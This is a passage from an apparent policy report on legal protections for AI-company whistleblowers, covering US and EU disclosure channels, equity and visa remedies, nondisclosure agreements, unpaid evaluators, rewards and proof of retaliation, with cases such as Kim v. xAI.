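No California whistleblower statute protects an AI worker who gives confidential information to a newspaper. A reporter cannot demand records and may not understand the ones they receive. Reporters also have no legal duty to leave out details that would help an attacker, and nobody can take those details back once the newspaper has published them.

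Publicity can still get results faster than officials can. OpenAI backed down within days after Vox revealed its exit agreements in 2024, while the complaint to the SEC came more than a month later. Readers could judge those agreements for themselves, and publishing them endangered nobody. But press coverage of a model's score on a virology test would depend heavily on which experts the reporter called, because few readers could judge the score themselves.

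American law protects some leaks to the press by federal employees. The court held that Chambers, the police chief, could disclose the information about traffic accidents that she had given the *Washington Post*. In 2003 the air marshal Robert MacLean told a reporter that the government was cancelling marshals on overnight flights despite a warning about hijackings. The government reversed the decision and later fired him. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency's secrecy regulations did not deprive him of protection. His case shows why a rule for AI would be difficult. Publicity led the government to restore the marshals, but if the government had not reacted, hijackers would have learned which flights lacked them.

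Transformer's article is by a journalist who covered Edward Snowden's documents for the *Guardian* and has found that whistleblowers usually approach the media as a last resort. Almost all had already tried an official channel. This is some reason to doubt that protecting last-resort disclosures would produce a flood of leaks, although the law might change who comes forward.

### The European Union's approach

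The European Union gives AI workers a dedicated government channel and, in some circumstances, protection for going public. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes an online tool that the European Commission launched in November 2025 for anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act. The reports go straight to the Commission's AI Office, which helps enforce the act, instead of to a national authority.

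As the law stood when the guide appeared in January 2026, the Whistleblower Directive would protect reports of AI Act breaches only from 2 August 2026, about eight months after the tool became available. Until then, it covered only some AI-related reports, such as those about product safety, consumer protection or personal data. Someone who used the tool during those months to report a breach of only the AI Act would not have the directive's protection against retaliation.

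The directive protects only reports of breaches, but it counts conduct that defeats the purpose of an EU rule as a breach. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a tester who thinks her company is ignoring a grave danger will often have a breach to report. The EU may therefore protect many of the warnings that fall outside section 1102.5, even without a separate standard for reports of danger.

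Under the directive, a whistleblower may go public in either of two situations:

- She has reported to a public authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody has taken appropriate action within the directive's deadlines.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

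A tester with two weeks until a release might meet the imminent-danger condition without waiting for a reply. She would still need reasonable grounds to think that revealing the information was necessary to expose the breach, so she could not simply post the model's answers online.

Confidential reports to evaluators also fit poorly under the EU's whistleblowing directive. An evaluator is not a public authority, and a private report to one does not make anything public. But the directive lets a company appoint an outside party to run its internal reporting channel. If a company appointed an evaluator to do this, a report to the evaluator would count as internal.

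Ganz and Koch do not recommend that the United States copy the EU's protection for public disclosure. The EU rule depends on an authority that must respond by a deadline, and no American agency has such a duty towards AI whistleblowers. If an agency's silence counted as failure, employees could go public after almost any report. Otherwise, they might have to wait indefinitely. A mistaken disclosure could also do more damage in the United States, where most of the leading companies keep their secrets. Finally, companies that accept confidential reporting to officials would probably fight a bill that protected leaks to newspapers.

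The argument for protecting some public disclosures is that officials and executives have less reason to act on a warning if they know it will stay private. Congress could begin with a secure government channel that has deadlines. It could later protect employees who go public after that channel fails, as long as they reveal no weights, design details or instructions an attacker could use. An employee would then be protected for saying that a model failed a biological weapons test and that officials ignored the result, but not for publishing the test answers.

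### Matching information to a channel

The table lists recommended recipients for different kinds of information, but current American law does not protect all of these disclosures.

| Information | Best recipient | If that fails | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general fear about where AI is heading | Anyone, including the press | A different audience | Confidential facts, which the speaker does not need |
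| A suspected violation of law | A manager, or a government agency if managers are involved | A lawyer or another agency with power to investigate | Trade secrets that are not needed to show the violation |
| A dangerous test result before a release | A manager and a government office at the same time | The board and the Attorney General | Model weights |
| The model's dangerous answers, or a way around its safeguards | A government office with suitable experts, or an evaluator with access to the model | Another authorised expert | Everything, from the press and public |
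| Doubts about what a test result means | A colleague or an evaluator the company has engaged | An anonymous advice service, in general terms | Details that identify the model, from the advice service |
| Evidence that executives hid or ignored a warning | The board or a government agency | The press, if officials do not act | Technical details of the danger |
| Contract terms that stop people from speaking | A government agency or a lawyer | The press | Other employees' personal details |
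| Model weights or a complete model design | Nobody outside the company | Officials can inspect them on the company's premises | The files themselves |

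## Protecting the speaker's pay, visa and job

A tester who reports a real danger to the right official can still lose her salary, her shares and, if she works on a visa, her right to live in the United States. Accountants and nurses who speak up can also lose their jobs, so only some of these risks are unusual at AI companies. For each risk, lawmakers need to know what current law doesn't cover and whether the remedy would also suit other industries.

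### Thirty earlier whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what motivates and deters whistleblowers. Beri and Baker picked 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group, and used interviews, news reports and academic work to record dozens of facts about each. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries.

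Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, depending on whether cases with missing evidence are counted as retaliation. Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly. At least 87% seem to have had a moral motive and 27% a financial one, and at least a third also held a grudge.

An AI worker cannot use these percentages to estimate how likely her employer is to punish her. With only 30 cases, chance could move the retaliation figure by about 17 percentage points either way. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample favours famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded. A dramatic firing can make a case famous, which would push the figure up, while people whose employers silenced them early never reach such lists. The sample also leaves out everyone who decided not to speak, so it cannot show how many more people would come forward if the law protected them. Finally,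 43% of the cases involved governments, which, unlike many AI companies, do not pay their staff in shares.

The finding about motives is more useful, because it is supported by a study without the same bias towards famous cases. Beri and Baker cite research on 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who named integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons even though they could receive a share of any money recovered. If AI workers are similar, many of those who find a danger will already want to report it, and the main purpose of the law should be to protect their livelihoods when they do.

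### Pay in shares

Equity is a large part of what an AI worker can lose. Ganz and Koch put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give a fired whistleblower who wins her case double back pay, but it does not specify whether back pay includes equity.

| Award for two years out of work | If equity counts | If only salary counts |
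|---|---|---|
| Ordinary back pay | $1.1 million | $0.5–0.6 million |
| Double back pay | $2.2 million | $1.0–1.2 million |

Leaving out equity would reduce her award by at least $1 million, but double back pay on her salary alone would still roughly equal the $1.1 million she lost. Gitau and colleagues argue for including equity partly because a remedy covering 20% to 30% of the harm is inadequate. In the Anthropic figures, however, the share is higher, with salary alone making up 43% to 56% of pay even before doubling. Equity matters more under a law that awards only ordinary back pay, because without it she would recover about half of what she lost.

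The pay figures are self-reported, and the calculation assumes that the shares keep the same value. A lawsuit against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows why that assumption may be wrong. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) alleges that xAI fired the engineer Devin Kim in September 2025 for raising safety concerns, and partly to stop his equity from vesting. SpaceX bought xAI five months later and by June was planning what the complaint calls potentially the largest stock offering in history. If a company's shares rise sharply after it fires a worker, an award based on their value on the day she left could cover only a small part of her loss. A court could avoid this by ordering the company to issue the shares she would have earned.

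Gitau and colleagues note that courts disagree about whether workers can recover lost equity. Some have allowed it as damages, but others have called such losses speculative. In *Shah v. Skillz*, a California court held that stock options are not "wages". Gitau and colleagues think the federal bill probably lets a worker recover vested shares that the company has taken back. The bill also bans discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which should help former employees in Kokotajlo's position.

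A company can also put pressure on an employee by keeping her from selling her shares. Staff at a private company can often sell only when the company arranges a sale, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, so it could leave a whistleblower out of the next one. They want the law to state expressly that taking back equity is a form of retaliation. The same provision should cover exclusion from share sales.

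All of this would suit a general statute, because a biotechnology start-up can use shares the same way. AI companies are unusual mainly in how much money is at stake. Compensation is also a weak deterrent for companies of their size, since $2.2 million is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. Such fines would work equally well in other industries.

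### Visas

Many people at frontier companies work in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, most commonly the H-1B. A worker on an H-1B who loses her job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave. Under the federal bill she may have to wait 180 days before suing, and by then she could be living in another country. She could also lose years of progress towards permanent residence.

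The bill bans retaliation at work but does not mention immigration status. Gitau and colleagues would count it as retaliation if a company withdrew or refused to renew a visa petition because of a protected disclosure. Their proposal would also let a worker with credible documents supporting her claim stay and work for up to two years, and renew that permission while her complaint was pending. The proposal borrows from the POWER Act, an earlier bill.

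Ganz and Koch would instead let her stay if there is reasonable cause to believe that the behaviour she disclosed took place. This is the wrong test because a tester who reasonably reports a danger but turns out to be mistaken could lose the right to stay, even though whistleblower law protects her. Officials should ask whether there is reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated.

Some workers might file weak complaints to stay in the country longer. Congress could limit this by ending the permission once the Labor Department finds no reasonable cause, subject to an appeal.

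Hospitals, universities and ordinary software firms sponsor H-1B workers too, so the rule need not be specific to AI. It must be federal, because California cannot give anyone permission to stay in the country. Beri and Baker suggest giving foreign whistleblowers S visas, which are for people who help with criminal investigations. These visas could help someone abroad who knows about chip smuggling, but not a tester whose company has broken no law.

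### Agreements that keep people quiet

When Senator Chris Coons (2025) and Senator Grassley introduced the federal bill, they said that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage AI workers from going to the government. The bill would solve only part of that problem. A company could not enforce such an agreement against someone who had made a protected disclosure, but it could still ask workers to sign one, as OpenAI asked departing staff to do until 2024. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 GAO report that found that sweeping agreements deter reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know they can't be enforced.

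Gitau and colleagues want to copy the SEC's Rule 21F-17, under which an agreement can itself be a violation even if it never silenced anybody. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. But Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, reports that the agency has since put less emphasis on these cases. Enforcement of an AI version could also depend on an agency's priorities, because an employee who has only signed an agreement has no lost pay to sue for. Congress could reduce that dependence by letting the employee claim a fixed sum.

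Companies need confidentiality agreements to protect things like model weights, but Kiefer (2025) argues in *Filling the A.I. Gap* that they also use these agreements to suppress dissent. Other companies could easily comply with the proposed rule by stating clearly that the agreement does not restrict protected disclosures. The Defend Trade Secrets Act already encourages a similar notice in every industry. An employer that leaves notice of the act's whistleblower immunity out of its confidentiality agreements cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from the employee under the act.

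Many employment contracts also require workers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Because Kim sued in court, anyone can read his allegations about safety at xAI, which an arbitrator would have heard in private. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, the bill would stop companies from using contracts or forced arbitration to take away its protections. Sarbanes-Oxley already bans such clauses for the claims it covers. States cannot easily do the same, because federal arbitration law overrides most state bans. The best solution would be a federal ban on these clauses for whistleblowers in every industry, and the AI bill would achieve part of that.

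### Warnings that are part of the job

A safety tester's ordinary work is to report dangers to her managers. If the company fires her for one of those reports, it may argue that she was only doing her job and never blew the whistle. Ganz and Koch say that states do not consistently protect such reports, known as duty speech, and want the law to protect them on the same terms as any other disclosure.

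California already does so for every industry, which should help Kim. He moved to xAI's safety team full-time in July 2025, and his complaint relies partly on a report he wrote there about racial bias in the company's model, Grok. His lawyers still have to show that he had reasonable cause to suspect a violation of law. They cite a federal ban on giving weapons instructions to someone known to be planning violence, consumer protection law, and a California policy statement on discrimination by AI. A danger standard would have let them argue more directly that Grok might help someone make a biological weapon.

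The law would protect a tester only for disclosing a violation or a danger, so a manager worried about no longer being able to criticise her work could still discipline her for running a test carelessly. Hospital safety officers and nuclear inspectors are in the same position, which makes California's general rule a good model for other states.

### Evaluators whom the company does not pay

The bill before the U.S. Congress defines an employer as someone who pays a covered individual for work. OpenAI does not pay Transluce's researchers, so the bill probably leaves them out. If one of them reported a dangerous model to the Attorney General and OpenAI ended her access in response, she would have little basis for a claim.

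Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone a company gives access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. They would also protect the evaluator's organisation, and ban retaliation by any company whose contract lets it influence the evaluator's work. They point out that federal law already protects the employees of government contractors, and that in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court extended Sarbanes-Oxley to employees of a public company's contractors. But these precedents mainly protect a contractor's employee from the contractor itself, so they are of limited help to an evaluator, who also needs protection from the company she is evaluating.

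The usual remedies do not fit either, because double back pay is worth nothing to an evaluator the company never paid. A court could order the company to restore the evaluator's access. But companies give most evaluators access voluntarily, and some might stop if they thought they could never withdraw it. A better rule would let a company withdraw access for any reason except a protected disclosure, and would fine a company that broke the rule.

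The written agreement requirement leaves out researchers who test released models without an invitation. Sayidali and colleagues want protection for them too, because a company can suspend their accounts when they find something embarrassing. Protecting their accounts is harder to justify, because a researcher who tries to get weapons instructions out of a model can look exactly like an attacker, and the company must be able to suspend both. The law could still protect an independent researcher from being sued for reporting her results to the government.

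People who look for security flaws in ordinary software face similar threats. But inspectors in older industries often have a legal right of entry or a paid contract, while AI evaluators may depend entirely on access that the company can withdraw. Of the protections discussed here, protection for these evaluators has the strongest case for inclusion in an AI statute.

### Rewards

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of sanctions, but only when the sanctions exceed $1 million. On a $50 million penalty, a whistleblower would receive $5 million to $15 million. If a danger is lawful, there is no penalty to share, so the whistleblower gets nothing. The tester with the biological weapons results could save many lives and earn no reward unless the release broke some law.

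Even a violation of SB 53 would produce a modest award. The law caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation, so a whistleblower paid at the SEC's percentages would receive between $100,000 and $300,000, at most what the Anthropic engineer earns in about six and a half months.

Beri and Baker recommend rewarding AI whistleblowers with a higher percentage of penalties than the SEC pays, unless the penalties are very large. Only four people in their sample used a formal process that could have paid them, so the 27% with financial motives may understate how much money can matter. They cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report wrongdoing, although the evidence conflicts on whether payment weakens moral motives. They also cite an economic model in which the best reward rises with how much the company gains from breaking the law and how much the whistleblower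 loses by reporting it. Both could be large in AI. This is a good argument for rewarding reports of violations, but it applies only where a law prohibits the conduct.

Rewards risk attracting false alarms. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and gave awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker argue that false tips have little effect on whether companies obey the law, so long as regulators rarely punish anyone because of them. But staff still have to read the tips, and Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort them, or about 500 to 830 tips per person each year. An AI office that needs to spot an urgent danger within two days could not operate with that workload.

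A government could pay a fixed sum for reports of lawful dangers, but this would lead to more false alarms. Suppose it paid $500,000 for each danger that an investigation confirmed. An employee who thought her evidence had a 2% chance of holding up could expect $10,000 on average for an anonymous report that might take her an afternoon to file. The office would also have to decide which dangers were real enough to pay for, and experts would often disagree.

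Rewards can also change where people report. Under a Justice Department programme launched in 2024, a whistleblower can earn money only for information the government does not already have. Debevoise warns that this encourages employees to go to the department before telling their company. That order may not matter much for an old fraud, but it could waste valuable time just before a model's release.

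When a whistleblower reports a danger that breaks no law, replacing her lost income would be better than offering her a reward. If she were fired, a public fund could pay her salary and legal costs once the Labor Department found reasonable cause to believe that her employer had retaliated. The fund could recover the money from the company if she won her case. Because it would only cover losses, people would have less reason to invent a danger. Where a company had broken the law and paid a large penalty, the whistleblower could still receive a percentage of it.

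### Proving why the company fired her

A whistleblower must prove retaliation to get any of these remedies. The federal bill uses the same contributing-factor test as SB 53, under which her disclosure need not have been the main reason for the company's decision. If a manager fired her both for missing deadlines and for "slowing down launches" with her warnings, she has met the test. The employer's burden is heavier. It must show by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have fired her anyway, which means showing that this is highly probable, not just more likely than not.

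California uses the same test for lawsuits under section 1102.5. Since 2024, state law has also presumed retaliation if an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of certain protected acts. Before then, according to Equal Rights Advocates, the state's Labor Commissioner could not pursue many claims because workers struggled to show their employers' motives. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497* (2023) ties the presumption to section 98.6 of the Labor Code and to the state's equal pay law, not directly to section 1102.5. The presumption still helps whistleblowers because, as LCW explains, section 98.6 also covers some of the whistleblowing that section 1102.5 protects.

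The presumption helps the worker with only the first step of the three-step process described in Crowell & Moring's *Amendments to California’s Retaliation Law Lighten the Burden for Employees*. The employer can then answer with a legitimate reason, which returns the burden to the worker. An employer faces a much heavier burden under the contributing-factor test, so a whistleblower has good reason to sue under both sections, as Kim has done.

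Kim's allegations show what useful evidence of retaliation can look like. He says he briefed Musk on his safety project on a Friday, and that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, fired him the following Monday, shortly before he was due to present his findings. Ba allegedly told him the project was "not working out", then repeatedly changed his explanation in a later conversation with the company's safety adviser. Shifting reasons like these suggest that an employer may be hiding the real one. Kim's claims are still allegations, and xAI could show that it had a good reason to fire him.

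If the law presumes retaliation only within 90 days of a disclosure, a company can wait until day 91, while a tester who reports a danger every month is always within the period. Legislators could deal with the second problem by applying the presumption only when the employer knew about a specific disclosure and then made a new decision against her. Lengthening the period to deal with the first would also cover more dismissals that have nothing to do with whistleblowing.

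### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

In January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy. She had opposed an "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT, which Altman had announced in October, according to TechSpot. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that the firing followed a leave of absence. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* quotes Beiermeister calling the company's allegation of sex discrimination "absolutely false".

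The 90-day presumption might or might not apply to her. If she objected in October and OpenAI fired her in early January, 10 to 14 weeks passed, and 90 days is just under 13 weeks. If she objected again later, as the account by Sayidali and colleagues suggests, the dismissal would fall well within the 90 days.

It is harder to tell whether her objections were protected. Section 1102.5 does not protect an employee for opposing a product because it is unwise. She would need to have told someone at OpenAI that the product might break a law, perhaps one that protects children. The danger standard would suit her child-safety concerns better, though the federal bill would also require her to reasonably believe that OpenAI had failed to respond appropriately.

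If her objections were protected and contributed to the decision, OpenAI would have to show that it would have fired an equally senior executive who had supported adult mode but faced the same accusation. Her lawyers would want to know when the colleague complained, whether the investigators knew about her objections, and what OpenAI had done in similar cases. The company holds nearly all of this evidence, which is a good reason to put the heavier burden of proof on it. But the colleague also had a right to complain. If the evidence showed that he was telling the truth and that OpenAI had treated others the same way, the company should win.
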